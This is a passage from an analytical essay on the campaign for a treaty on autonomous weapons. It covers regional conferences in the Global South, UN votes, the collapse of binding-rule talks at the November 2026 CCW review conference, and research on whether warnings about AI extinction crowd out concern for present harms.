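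Sierra Leone brought together members of ECOWAS, the West African regional bloc, in Freetown in April 2024. In his opening *Keynote Address* (2024), President Julius Maada Bio called the conference the first African regional meeting on the subject. In ECOWAS's *Communiqué of the Regional Conference on the Peace and Security Aspects* (2024), the delegates recalled that badly regulated arms trafficking had already worsened conflict and terrorism in West Africa. They expected autonomous weapons to become easy to copy, and so easy for armed groups to buy. They also said AI could help their economies if countries developed and shared it fairly, but could deepen inequality otherwise.

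| Ground for a treaty | Belén, February 2023 | CARICOM, September 2023 | Freetown, April 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm to civilians | In general terms | In general terms | In general terms |
| Discrimination | No | Yes, by race, nationality, class, religion, gender and age, among others | Yes, as prejudice and inequality |
| Arms races and escalation | Only as challenges to peace and security | Spread of the weapons and unintended escalation | Both |
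| Use by armed groups | No | Yes, with criminals and terrorists | Yes, with criminals and terrorists |
| Danger to humanity as a whole | No | No | No |

Campaigners from elsewhere influenced these texts. Docherty addressed the Belén conference. According to Stop Killer Robots' *Historic Declaration Adopted at CARICOM Conference*, the coalition was a partner in the Port of Spain meeting, and its term "digital dehumanisation" appears in both the CARICOM and Freetown texts. The worries about gangs, smuggled weapons and long sea borders are more likely the governments' own, because the coalition's case has mostly been about armies and machines that reduce people to data.

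Caribbean and West African governments are at least as afraid of criminals and rebels at home as of the rich countries that build the weapons. Their citizens may also fear their own governments. In 2025 the government of Haiti, a CARICOM member, began attacking gangs with small explosive drones, and a strike in Port-au-Prince that September killed several children. Those drones had human pilots, but the CARICOM Declaration would ban autonomous weapons that target people, and the ban would presumably apply to a government's drones as well as a gang's.

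Little can be concluded from the absence of extinction, since the delegates were discussing weapons and the Belén meeting took place three months before the Center for AI Safety published its sentence. But the other two meetings came after it, when the idea was famous and easy to mention, and the delegates apparently didn't need it. When CARICOM addressed the General Assembly's disarmament committee in 2025, it listed emerging technologies alongside weapons of mass destruction as threats to the world, but its stated concern about new technology was that it could destabilise security.

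### Who will be on the receiving end?

Eberechukwu Owuamanam is much blunter than the governments, which use diplomatic language. He is training to be a Jesuit priest and has spent years doing humanitarian work in conflict-affected parts of Nigeria. He argued on an ICRC blog in August 2026 that automated force will do the most harm to people who can neither build it nor respond to it, and complained that others discuss the Global South without listening to it (Owuamanam 2026).

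Owuamanam begins with military spending. The United States, China and Russia accounted for just over half of the world's total in 2025, and a few firms in those countries decide what to build. He expects small leads in speed and deadliness to grow. A country that can attack without risking its own soldiers also has less reason to hesitate before going to war, while the people it attacks are in as much danger as before. He compares this with the First Matabele War of 1893, in what is now Zimbabwe, when colonial forces turned Maxim guns on men armed largely with spears and shields. He writes that better technology produced massacres and helped to keep Africans under foreign rule for generations.

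Owuamanam then says the lead will not last. Fewer than ten countries had armed drones in 2010. More than forty have them now, and over 65 armed groups have drones of some kind. He expects autonomous weapons to spread the same way, until nobody can control them.

The Maxim gun comparison fits only the early years of this forecast. The later years sound more like the history of the Kalashnikov rifle, and Sudan already looks like them. Deen (2026), in *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*, cites a UN report that drone attacks in Darfur and North Kordofan killed at least 19 people in one weekend, ten of them children. The two main sides in that war are both Sudanese and use drones from abroad, and there is no sign that these drones chose their own targets. The victims had no means of striking back, as Owuamanam predicts, but their attackers were not great powers. So a treaty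 would have to restrain buyers and middlemen as well as the countries that invent the weapons.

Owuamanam also treats the 2020 report from Libya as proof that a machine has already killed without a human decision, which is more than the UN panel said. His main objection, that somebody should be conscious of each death and choose it, would hold even if no autonomous weapon had ever been fired.

Owuamanam also appeals to humanity as a whole. He writes of a path along which humanity "loses oversight of its own instruments of violence", and presents the demand for a treaty as the wish of most of humankind. He treats the danger everyone shares and the danger that falls more heavily on some people as parts of the same argument, but spends most of his time on the second because he thinks others leave it out.

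### Reasons to care about highly capable AI

*Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI* (2024) starts from a similar inequality but reaches a different conclusion. Cecil Abungu, Marie Victoire Iradukunda and three colleagues wrote it for a Canadian think tank. Abungu coordinates the ILINA Program, an African research group on AI safety where Iradukunda used to be a fellow. They define highly capable AI as systems that do economically valuable work at least as well as people, and they expected such systems within five to ten years.

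They argue that such systems would do more damage in countries with weak institutions, frequent wars and economies built on cheap labour. Many poorer countries have grown by doing work for less money than people in rich countries would accept. If software can handle customer calls and IT support, companies in rich countries have less reason to send that work abroad, and better robots could later do the same for factory work. The countries that lose the work would also lose export income, while most of the profit would go to the countries that own the AI.

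The paper lists five other dangers. AI could make wars larger, more frequent and more severe, which matters most in places that already have many wars. Africa alone had more than fifty conflicts between non-state groups in 2017. AI could also manipulate people on a new scale, push aside cultures that already have little influence, and help repressive governments stay in power. Finally, nobody has a reliable way to make the most advanced models act in line with good human values, and Abungu and colleagues think that failing to find one could cause enormous loss of life, "possibly up to human extinction".

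The last danger, extinction, doesn't fit the argument as well as the other five. Abungu and colleagues say that AI will harm the Global South disproportionately, but a government in Nairobi has the same reason to prevent extinction as one in Ottawa, and less power to do so.

Singh and Vale, who complained that institutions in rich countries decide which AI risks get studied, could point out that Abungu is affiliated with Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. But five of the paper's six arguments don't concern extinction, and the loss of call centre work is a real concern whether or not Cambridge studies it. It would also be strange to say that people in the Global South should set their own priorities and then discount those who worry about losing control of AI.

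### Where the two arguments conflict

Owuamanam and Abungu's group agree that the harm will be unequal, that war is one of the main ways it will happen, and that the people most exposed should have more influence. A government can support both a treaty on autonomous weapons and limits on the most capable models.

They differ over how much a weapons treaty would achieve. Owuamanam wants to take AI out of the arms race and keep it for schools, medicine and trade, to which he thinks the Global South has as good a claim as anyone. Abungu and colleagues expect much of the damage from AI to come through the civilian economy. A weapons treaty would not affect a model that puts Filipino call centre workers out of a job, for example. They therefore want anyone who cares about the Global South to try to influence how companies develop models, and warn that general concern about AI is not enough.

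Human values are another source of disagreement. Abungu's group treats the lack of a reliable way to keep AI in line with them as a technical problem that has to be solved. Owuamanam asks whose values they would be, and says that African, Asian and Indigenous American traditions should help to decide. Both could be right. Agreeing on values would do little good if engineers could not make AI follow them, and Owuamanam would not be satisfied with AI that reliably followed the values of one Californian company.

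The hardest conflict may be over officials' time. Abungu and colleagues accept that poverty and war already take up most of these governments' resources. Richards reports that in the Port of Spain declaration, Caribbean governments asked outsiders for money and technical help just to take a meaningful part in the talks on weapons. A foreign ministry with two people working on disarmament can't easily follow the talks on advanced AI as well. This is a practical version of the distraction hypothesis, although here each cause would draw officials away from the other, and both are largely about future harm.

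### The votes in the General Assembly

Owuamanam warns against treating the Global South as "a single voting bloc", and votes in the UN General Assembly support his warning. Every member state has one vote there and none has a veto, so the Assembly's records give the best overall picture of where countries stand.

Austria and 42 co-sponsors put forward the UN General Assembly's first resolution on autonomous weapons in 2023. The Assembly's disarmament committee approved it on 1 November by 164 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions. The United Nations' *First Committee Report 2023* (2023) lists Belarus, India, Mali, Niger and Russia as the five against. The whole Assembly adopted the resolution on 22 December by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions (UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2023)). Niger moved from opposing to abstaining. The other abstainers were Madagascar, South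 Sudan, China, Iran, Israel, North Korea, Saudi Arabia, Syria, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates, according to Human Rights Watch (2024).

India's reasons are the best known. Its diplomats have argued that a binding treaty is premature and that the subject belongs in the CCW, where members weigh military needs alongside humanitarian ones. They say a second set of talks would duplicate the work. India also has its own weapons to protect. Human Rights Watch lists India, China, Iran, Israel and Turkey among the states that voted no or abstained while investing heavily in military AI.

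The most likely explanation for Mali's and Niger's votes is that their military rulers were moving closer to Russia at the time. Neither country was building such weapons on any scale. Both announced in January 2024 that they were leaving ECOWAS, so the Freetown communiqué, adopted that April, may not reflect their views.

The resolution of December 2024 passed by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions (UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024)). Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against. India moved from voting against to abstaining, and Iran and Saudi Arabia abstained again. The resolution of December 2025 passed by 164 votes to 6. The United States, which had supported the first two resolutions, voted against it.

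Voting for the 2023 and 2024 resolutions, as the United States did, committed no country to a treaty. The first resolution asked the Secretary-General to collect countries' opinions, and the second arranged consultations in New York in May 2025. The campaign's own count is a better measure of support. *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the campaign counts 130 countries in favour of binding rules, of which only a little over 70 have said they are ready to start negotiating. A majority of countries is also not necessarily a majority of people. India and China have more than a third of the world's population, and neither voted for the resolution in 2023.

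Older alliances are divided too. Docherty and Wareham list the Non-Aligned Movement, with 125 states by their count, among the groups that have promoted a treaty. But they also name India, which helped found the movement, as one of the three countries that had most consistently resisted negotiations. Pakistan, India's neighbour and rival, was the first state to call for a ban, in 2013. One reason may be that Pakistan would probably lose an arms race against a much larger economy.

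The Philippines has made that reasoning explicit. An article on Rappler setting out the country's position warned of arms races and asymmetries that favour major powers over smaller states. In Geneva, the Philippines joined other countries in proposing a binding protocol. The Philippine Department of Foreign Affairs says it also made the moral argument, telling the Belén conference that humans must never become "mere data sets" for machines to interpret.

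### Who has a seat in Geneva?

The CCW has 128 members and the UN has 193, so more than sixty countries have no part in the CCW's decisions. Many of them are small or poor. Melanie Regimbal of the UN's disarmament office told the Port of Spain conference that one aim was to bring in the many Caribbean states outside the convention. *Latin American and Caribbean states lead the way towards a treaty*, by Article 36, a British group that campaigns on weapons, welcomed the Belén meeting partly because it gave such states a place in the discussion.

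In practice, the consensus rule mainly protects members who are happy with things as they are, though it is meant to protect every member, however small. Panama could block a new protocol just as Russia could, but it wants new rules, which 127 other governments would have to accept. Inés Pousadela of CIVICUS, an international alliance of civil society groups, wrote from Montevideo in December 2025 that India, Israel, Russia and the United States had used the rule to stall for years. Her article, Inter Press Service's *Killer Robots*, described the General Assembly's resolutions as a way round those four countries.

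The argument for staying with the CCW is that it includes the countries that build the weapons, so if they agreed to a protocol, it would bind the countries that matter most. Supporters of this view had one more chance to prove it at the convention's five-yearly review conference in November 2026.

### The November 2026 conference

The most widely supported plan was to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. According to Løvold, a clear majority backed it early in the week, and about a dozen states wanted to finish within one year. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026) lists seven countries that led the push for the one-year deadline: Austria, Belgium, Ireland, New Zealand and three Latin American states, Brazil, Mexico and Panama. The Secretary-General and the ICRC also wanted binding rules.

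In a working paper of 4 November, the United States had instead proposed five more years of expert talks on a non-binding text. Edwards reports that American officials argued that existing law already covers autonomous weapons and that governments can update voluntary rules faster than a treaty. They added that autonomy can reduce the danger to civilians, which is close to what Ronald Arkin predicted before the campaign began. The argument deserves an answer, though it is harder to accept from a government that is expanding its own arsenal. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* that the Pentagon had set up an Autonomous Warfare Command the month before.

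Russia stopped the conference from adopting its agenda on Monday 16 November, in a dispute over the European Union's right to speak. Delegates met informally all week to get round this. Two EU diplomats said that the United Kingdom, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel were also resisting binding rules, according to Stanciuc. France wanted a mixture of binding and voluntary parts, and Germany spoke of an "international instrument" rather than a protocol. India was not on the diplomats' list, and may have changed its mind or let other countries object.

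Løvold describes how the wording was gradually weakened. By Thursday evening someone had proposed an alternative to every important term, including "consider and formulate" for "negotiate". On Friday afternoon the protocol became a "framework protocol", a term nobody seemed able to explain. The majority then gave up the word "protocol" and settled for an instrument with binding and non-binding elements. In the draft at about two on Saturday morning, states would still "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia objected to both "negotiate" and "including prohibitions and restrictions", and its chief delegate reportedly said that Moscow had not authorised negotiations of any kind. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the phrase about prohibitions and restrictions was gone.

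Negotiators announced the result an hour later. Members will "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" on autonomous weapons during 2027 and 2028, and the expert group will report in 2028. They have not decided whether the instrument will be binding, and any member can still block it at the end.

Brazil, Ireland, Belgium and Austria softened their positions in the last hours of the talks. A Brazilian diplomat told Politico, whose report Stanciuc summarises, that they feared leaving with nothing. That is understandable, but the states that wanted a treaty made nearly all the concessions, and Russia had to offer nothing in return. Pakistan had told delegates on Tuesday that the convention's credibility depended on the decision.

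The Stop Killer Robots campaign complained that governments had failed to set out a clear path to a binding instrument, and Verity Coyle of Human Rights Watch called the outcome disappointing when the technology was moving so fast, according to the Russian news agency Sputnik. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute predicted that the "empty agreement" would drag the talks out for years. Elke Schwarz, a political theorist in London, called the agreement a damp squib and questioned whether the CCW was still a workable forum. The ICRC said only that it regretted the result. The conference's president, however, expected the next two years of work to establish which weapons the law should ban and which it should regulate.

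### Leaving the CCW

As early as 2023, Docherty and Wareham had recommended negotiating outside the CCW. They pointed out that willing states had negotiated each of the bans on mines, cluster munitions and nuclear weapons in 15 months or less, once they could decide by vote. The Caribbean governments had also encouraged work in the General Assembly, where all of them have a seat. Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute told *Newsweek* during the conference that states should use every mechanism inside and outside the CCW.

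Tariq Rauf, a former official of the International Atomic Energy Agency, told Deen that the states most committed to binding rules are increasingly ready to leave the CCW. He thinks their decision will depend on what the CCW produces by 2028 and on their own nerve. Distrust of the European Union is also an obstacle, according to Rauf. Many delegations now regard the EU as hypocritical because it loudly condemns Russia's war in Ukraine but has said much less about Gaza and the attacks on Iran. Three of the seven states that led the push for a treaty in Geneva belong to the EU, so a new process would probably attract more of the Global South if Brazil, Mexico or Sierra Leone launched it.

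A treaty among willing states could forbid their own armies and police to use these weapons, and might in time make the weapons disreputable elsewhere, as the mine ban did with landmines. But the governments that met in Port of Spain and Freetown also want to keep the weapons away from gangs and armed groups. For that they need the cooperation of the countries that make and sell the parts, so it matters to them whether those countries join. The drones that attacked Zaporizhzhia used an American computer that resellers had got into Russia.

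## How do people respond to each appeal, and does one crowd out the other?

People can worry more about one danger without worrying less about another, whereas a small foreign ministry has limited staff time to divide between issues. Someone who reads that AI could end humanity might care less about the people it already harms, or might grow warier of AI in general and care more about them. The distraction hypothesis predicts that readers will care less about those people, and researchers can test that.

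### Extinction headlines and concern about present harms

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 people. Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, registered their predictions in advance, which made it harder to fit a hypothesis to the results afterwards.

Each experiment had four groups. One read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, with a few lines of text under each. Another read five about AI's immediate dangers, a third read five about its benefits, and a control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that they would differ in topic but not in writing quality.

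Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. In Study 1, on 1 February 2024, 3,000 Americans judged how likely AI was to cause each outcome or be capable of causing it. Hoes and Gilardi realised that this question combined different things. In Study 2, on 21 May, they asked 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons how likely each outcome was within ten years and, separately, how significant its impact would be if it happened. In Study 3, on 13 June, 4,800 Americans answered all three questions.

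The extinction headlines did make people more worried about extinction. They raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in Study 1 and by 0.25 in Study 3. For the distraction hypothesis, though, the important ratings are those of immediate harms:

| Effect of extinction headlines on ratings of immediate harms | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
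| Capability (1 to 5) | +0.18 (p < 0.01) | n/a | +0.12 (p = 0.22) |
| Capability (1 to 10) | n/a | n/a | +0.14 (p = 0.56) |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | n/a | +0.36 (p = 0.37) | +0.07 (p = 0.71) |
| Impact (1 to 10) | n/a | −0.42 (p = 0.051) | +0.11 (p = 0.67) |

A p-value is the probability of seeing an effect at least this large if the headlines made no difference, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. Three or four of the 69 hypotheses Hoes and Gilardi registered would pass that test by luck alone, so the p-values in the table are adjusted upwards.

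The critics' best evidence comes from Study 2, where people who had read about extinction thought immediate harms would matter less if they happened, by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. The adjusted p-value of 0.051 just misses the usual threshold, but it is hardly different from 0.049, so that alone is no reason to ignore the result. A better reason for doubt is that Study 3 found a slight rise instead, which could easily be chance. Study 3 had more participants, and each of them rated every statement, whereas each person in Study 2 rated only one statement of each kind, picked at random. A simple average of the two results is a fall of about 0.15 points, which would be a small distraction if it is real. But half the people in Study 2 were British and nobody in Study 3 was, so the effect may still exist among British people.

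In Study 1, by contrast, reading about extinction also made people think AI more capable of immediate harm, perhaps because the warning made them warier of the whole technology. That effect also weakened in Study 3. Hoes and Gilardi conclude that they found no consistent evidence of distraction, which is a fair summary and more cautious than their title.

The experiments have limits that matter for the argument about war. The participants, all British or American, read one set of headlines once. The immediate harms were things like bias, misinformation and lost jobs, which could affect the participants themselves. Nobody was asked to consider a family killed in an air strike. Participants could also rate both dangers nine out of ten, whereas a foundation or a foreign ministry has to choose which to prioritise.

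### After three years of warnings

Polls give a rough idea of how people respond to repeated warnings. If fear of extinction displaced other worries, those worries should have shrunk as the fear grew.

YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of American liberals concerned that AI will end humanity has risen from 42% in 2023 to 61% now, while the share of conservatives has barely changed, from 45% to 44%. Worry about jobs has also grown over much of the same period. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released in March, found that 70% of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, up from 56% a year earlier. McClain and Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, found that young people were growing more concerned about AI and worried that it would take jobs.

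Jacob Coxon's resignation on 8 September 2026 brought the warnings to a far larger audience than any experiment could. Ten days later, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported that most Americans worried that AI would act on its own to harm people. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September under the same title as the March poll, found 73% concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Yet 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, compared with 55% in March, a change well within the margin of error. Asked which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose AI agents acting on their own.

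*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) describes a poll of 2,140 American adults conducted between 24 and 28 September. About eight in ten wanted the government to prioritize keeping AI under human control, and about eight in ten wanted it to prioritize protecting workers, so at least about six in ten must have wanted both.

A strong distraction effect ought to be visible somewhere in these figures, and there is no sign of one. This doesn't prove that the warnings were harmless. AI became more capable and more common during these years, which would have increased every kind of worry, and concern about jobs might have risen even faster if nobody had mentioned extinction.

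One reason may be that few people give extinction much thought, even when they believe in it. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reported a survey of 3,008 registered American voters in May and June 2026. It found that 27% thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct, but only 6% of all voters put AI among their top two issues, and about 2% did both. A fear that so few voters treat as a priority can't crowd out many other concerns. Privacy and misinformation also worry far more people. In a separate survey, YouGov found 41% of Americans concerned that some technology would end the human race, compared with 84% concerned about its effect on misinformation.

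### What governments and funders pay attention to

Officials could still neglect present harms even if voters don't. A minister with one summit to organise and one budget to spend has to choose between priorities, which a survey participant can avoid. *The Stories We Govern By*, a paper from August 2025, argues that shared stories about AI's dangers shape what governments put on their agendas, what they fund and which rules they consider. That influence could plausibly lead officials to neglect present harms, but the argument doesn't show that it does.

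Domínguez Hernández, Katell and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping the individual, social, and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models*, claim that this crowding out has already happened. They say the UK's AI Safety Summit of November 2023 and the G7's Hiroshima process, in which seven rich countries discussed rules for AI, gave priority to speculative catastrophes. In their view, this created a "visibility gap" between those risks and AI's actual effects on people.

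Domínguez Hernández and colleagues reviewed 167 papers on the harms of large AI models and sorted the harms into 14 categories. The review is good evidence that academics kept studying present harms, especially bias and discrimination. It can't show how much time governments spent on those harms, and its newest paper dates from October 2023, before the summit.

The summit's programme does support them, however. Three of its four roundtables on risk covered subjects related to catastrophe or loss of control, and the fourth covered democracy, human rights and fairness. The organisers had said beforehand that they did not mean to play down bias or job losses, which they thought existing international talks and national governments could handle better. That division of work is sensible if those talks and governments are dealing with bias and job losses.

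President Joe Biden's executive order on AI, signed two days before the summit opened, dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as the dangers of the most powerful models. Joy Buolamwini, whose book that autumn warned that fear of extinction was distracting lawmakers from existing harms, praised the order as comprehensive. It left most military uses of AI to a separate memorandum. President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025 because he thought it hindered innovation, so talk of extinction was hardly to blame.

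Funders also kept supporting the critics after the warnings about extinction. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave Buolamwini's Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years. In August 2023, three months after the statement on extinction, it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, about four times as much per year. The Distributed AI Research Institute, founded by Timnit Gebru, also got a larger annual sum than before. That November ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work on AI's present effects. Foundations take months to decide on grants, so some of these decisions may predate the warnings.

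Google searches for algorithmic bias and AI ethics rose after the spring of 2023, when the risk of extinction from AI was in the news. Searches for lethal autonomous weapons were somewhat lower than in the preceding months, as the distraction hypothesis predicts. But after adjusting for general interest in AI, searches for these weapons did not tend to fall when interest in extinction rose. Extinction may not have taken up much attention, since people in the United States and elsewhere rarely searched for "AI extinction" even at the height of the publicity.

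The critics' strongest evidence is about institutions that governments have set up since then. *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (2026) examines the new public institutes for AI safety, which have an average budget of $10 million and a few dozen staff each. Their job is to test the most advanced models for dangers such as cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and election interference. They have no mandate to check the systems that decide who gets welfare payments or farm credit in poorer countries. The only institutes in the Global South are in Kenya and Singapore, which is richer than most of Europe.

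*Global Index on Responsible AI* (2026) similarly concludes that governments treat AI safety as a technical problem and do too little about harm to people. It also records progress that would be unlikely if governments were wholly distracted from such harm. Since its first edition, the index has found 306 new cases of a country's policy covering one of its topics, 203 of them in the Global South, though binding protections are still rare there.

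Fear of catastrophe has probably influenced which new bodies governments create and what they ask those bodies to test. It is much harder to show that the money spent on these bodies would otherwise have gone to people already suffering harm. Without that fear, a government might have set up a welfare watchdog or no new body at all.

Military AI barely appears in any of these measurements. Diplomats did not lose interest in it after the statement on extinction, however, since the General Assembly began holding yearly votes on autonomous weapons seven months later.

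### One victim or millions

Even if the two appeals don't interfere, one could still work better. Psychologists have long believed that people give more to help one particular person than to help a large group, a tendency called the identifiable victim effect. It would explain why a campaign might gain more from introducing one injured person than from citing the number of casualties.

In the best-known demonstration, published in 2007, Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Paul Slovic paid Americans $5 for filling in a survey and then invited them to donate some of it to the charity Save the Children. Some read about Rokia, a hungry seven-year-old girl in Mali, and others read figures on food shortages affecting millions of people in several African countries. In one of the experiments, people gave an average of $2.83 after reading about Rokia and $1.17 after reading the figures.

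Printing the figures alongside Rokia's story reduced gifts from $2.38 to $1.43. Telling people in advance about the identifiable victim effect didn't make them more generous towards the millions, and it made them give less to Rokia. The first result would be discouraging for disarmament campaigners, who normally put a survivor's story and the global casualty count in the same leaflet.

Later research makes the effect look much weaker. In 2016 Seyoung Lee and Thomas Feeley combined 41 results and found an average correlation of 0.05, which means that reading about an identified victim explained about 0.25% of the variation in how much people helped. The effect was larger when people saw a photograph of a single poor child who was not to blame for the situation. In 2023 Maximilian Maier, Yik Chun Wong and Gilad Feldman repeated two of the 2007 experiments with about a thousand people and found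 no effect. They also found signs that journals had been more willing to publish positive results.

The replication may have failed because it used imaginary donations, and it is easier to be generous when the money isn't real. Maier and colleagues thought their participants were simply insensitive to numbers and offered about as much for one child as for millions. If that is right, extinction framing may also have little effect, because someone who feels no more for three million people than for one is unlikely to feel much more for eight billion.

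An appeal to feed hungry children differs from a campaign to protect war victims by restraining an army. The closest real-world case to such a campaign is the photograph of Alan Kurdi, a two-year-old Syrian refugee whose body washed up on a Turkish beach in September 2015. By then the war had killed hundreds of thousands of people. Slovic and colleagues found that the number of daily donations to a Swedish Red Cross fund for Syrian refugees rose about a hundredfold in the week after newspapers printed the picture. Within about six weeks it was back near its earlier level. The picture of one identified child moved people in a way that years of casualty figures had not, but a campaign would have had only those few weeks to make use of the response.

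Robert Johns and Graeme Davies came closer to the disarmament case in four experiments published in 2019. They asked people in the United States and Britain about imaginary Western military action and varied the number of foreign civilians it killed. Support fell as the number rose. The number had much more influence than the victims' religion or descriptions that made them more human. Perhaps people react differently when judging their own government's actions than when deciding what to give away. If so, good casualty records may be worth at least as much as a moving portrait of a victim to a campaign to restrain an army. That would be a problem for opponents of autonomous weapons because they have very few deaths to count.

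The effect of naming a victim can depend on nationality, though. In 2007 Tehila Kogut and Ilana Ritov reported that their Israeli participants were especially willing to help a single named victim only if the victim was a compatriot. White had suspected that nationality played a part in his own invitation to Vienna. Naming a victim in Zaporizhzhia or Darfur may move an audience in Ohio less than naming an American would.

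None of these experiments tested a survivor speaking to a diplomat in person. Habib spoke to an ambassador who could help change a policy and who had to refuse him face to face. Strangers who read a paragraph about Rokia and could keep the $5 did not face that pressure. The small laboratory effects are therefore a reason to doubt that testimony moves the general public much, but a weaker reason to doubt that it moves negotiators.

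### How people judge extinction

Campaigners who talk about extinction usually assume that people see the death of everyone as far worse than any other disaster. Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber tested this in 2019 in studies with 2,507 people in the United States and Britain. They used a thought experiment from the philosopher Derek Parfit, which compares no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills most people (80% in their version) and one that kills everyone.

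Nearly everyone would rank no catastrophe as best, the deaths of 80% of people as worse, and the deaths of everyone as worst, but people disagree about which step down is bigger. Parfit thought the second was by far the bigger, because losing the last 20% would also prevent everything their descendants might have done. Only about 23% of the study's participants agreed. Most saw a greater difference between no catastrophe and the deaths of 80%.

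People's answers depended on the scenario. About 44% chose the last step when the victims were zebras, and about 47% did when the catastrophe sterilised people without killing them. Roughly three-quarters did when told that any survivors would build a far better world. Schubert, Caviola and Faber concluded that most people think first of the immediate deaths and suffering, and consider the long-term future only when prompted.

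Most listeners, then, probably hear a warning about extinction as a warning about a very large massacre, so the two appeals differ less to them than to a philosopher. This also counts against one version of the erasure charge, that Bostrom's trillions of future lives make present victims look tiny, because few ordinary people seem to count future lives that way. They may also misjudge how extinction compares with lesser harms. Participants in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments rated the impact of existential risks about as high as that of bias, misinformation and unemployment, which is a strange answer from anyone really picturing everyone dead.

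### Eighteen messages about AI

The clearest test of which warnings make people want to act came in October 2025. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) wrote 18 short messages about the dangers of AI, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Over two days, 1,063 Americans answered 15 questions each. Each question showed four messages chosen at random, and the respondent picked the most and the least compelling.

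Jobs ranked first and children second. Weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, mainly among older people and Trump voters. Existential risk had the lowest average score. According to the paper's abstract, it did worst in every demographic group, but in the detailed results it was last or second to last in most groups and fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

Trippenbach and colleagues offer several explanations. People avoid thinking about their own deaths, underestimate exponential growth, and find it hard to care about something that nobody they know has experienced. The last is the most convincing. Much of the first rests on a theory that reminders of death make people defensive, but 21 laboratories found no effect when they tried to repeat one of the theory's classic experiments.

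If people respond mainly to what could happen to them and their families, appeals about distant war victims have much the same weakness as appeals about extinction. An American parent can easily imagine losing a job or seeing a child become dependent on a chatbot, but not hearing a drone over the house. The two winning themes belong to neither of the appeals that campaigners have been arguing about. First-person storytelling isn't enough by itself either. One of the least popular messages was in the voice of a user whose AI therapist "made me doubt what's even real anymore", though this was one sentence from an invented speaker, so we can't infer much from it about Rutherford or Habib.

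A forced choice can show which message people prefer, but not how persuasive each one is. Someone who loves all four messages still has to put one last. A theme's score also depends on what it is compared with, so existential risk might have scored higher against three dull messages about data protection. With only three messages per theme, one bad message can lower the whole theme's score, as the therapist message did for mental health. And because every vote for one message is a vote the others don't get, the method builds in the competition that the distraction hypothesis is supposed to prove, so it can't show whether hearing about extinction makes people care more or less about jobs.

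The respondents also only said what they found compelling. Nobody checked whether they later signed a petition or called a member of Congress.

The people who ran the test wanted better ways to get the public to demand limits on AI. Trippenbach and Scala work for the Seismic Foundation, which tries to raise public concern about AI, and their co-authors came from Blue State, a campaign agency, and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. All of them take the risk of extinction seriously, so they had no obvious motive to make appeals based on it look unpopular, though an organisation that designs campaigns about everyday harms gains from evidence that such campaigns are needed.

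None of the 18 messages was about autonomous weapons or civilians whom AI had helped to kill, but other experiments partly fill that gap. In 2016 the political scientist Michael Horowitz found that Americans became more willing to develop autonomous weapons when they heard that other countries or armed groups might build them, or that the weapons would protect American troops. So the risk of an arms race, which campaigners cite as a reason for a treaty, can also be an argument for building the weapons first. A warning about extinction might backfire in the same way if listeners conclude that their side should develop the technology before its enemies do.

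In a later experiment with a large sample of Americans, Ondřej Rosendorf, Michal Smetana and Marek Vranka compared several objections to the weapons. People's opposition depended most on whether they believed the weapons would make more mistakes than human operators. The researchers found only limited evidence that concern for human dignity made people more opposed. The public seems to care more about casualties than dignity, and would presumably also care if an army produced good evidence that its machines killed fewer civilians.

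The American public currently leans towards the campaigners. In Quinnipiac's poll of March 2026, 51% opposed letting the military use AI to select targets and 36% supported it. Among adults born between 1997 and 2008, 69% were opposed. The question covers more than the coalition's treaty would ban, because it includes systems like Lavender as well as drones that select their own targets.

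## How did the nuclear weapons ban combine its victims with the survival of humanity?

Campaigners against nuclear weapons have appealed to both the suffering of individual victims and the survival of humanity, and in 2017 they won a treaty with both appeals in its preamble. Experiments on public opinion usually test the two as rival messages. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons is the closest thing to a real trial of whether they can be combined in one campaign. Combining them took decades, and the most famous early warning about the survival of the species hardly mentioned victims.

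### A warning to the species

In December 1954 the philosopher Bertrand Russell gave a BBC radio talk, "Man's Peril", about what a war with hydrogen bombs would do. According to McMaster University's *Remember your humanity, and forget the rest*, Russell thought an authoritative statement by scientists would be a first step towards avoiding such a war. Albert Einstein signed such a statement days before he died. Russell published it on 9 July 1955 as *The Russell-Einstein Manifesto*, with eleven signatories, most of them physicists.

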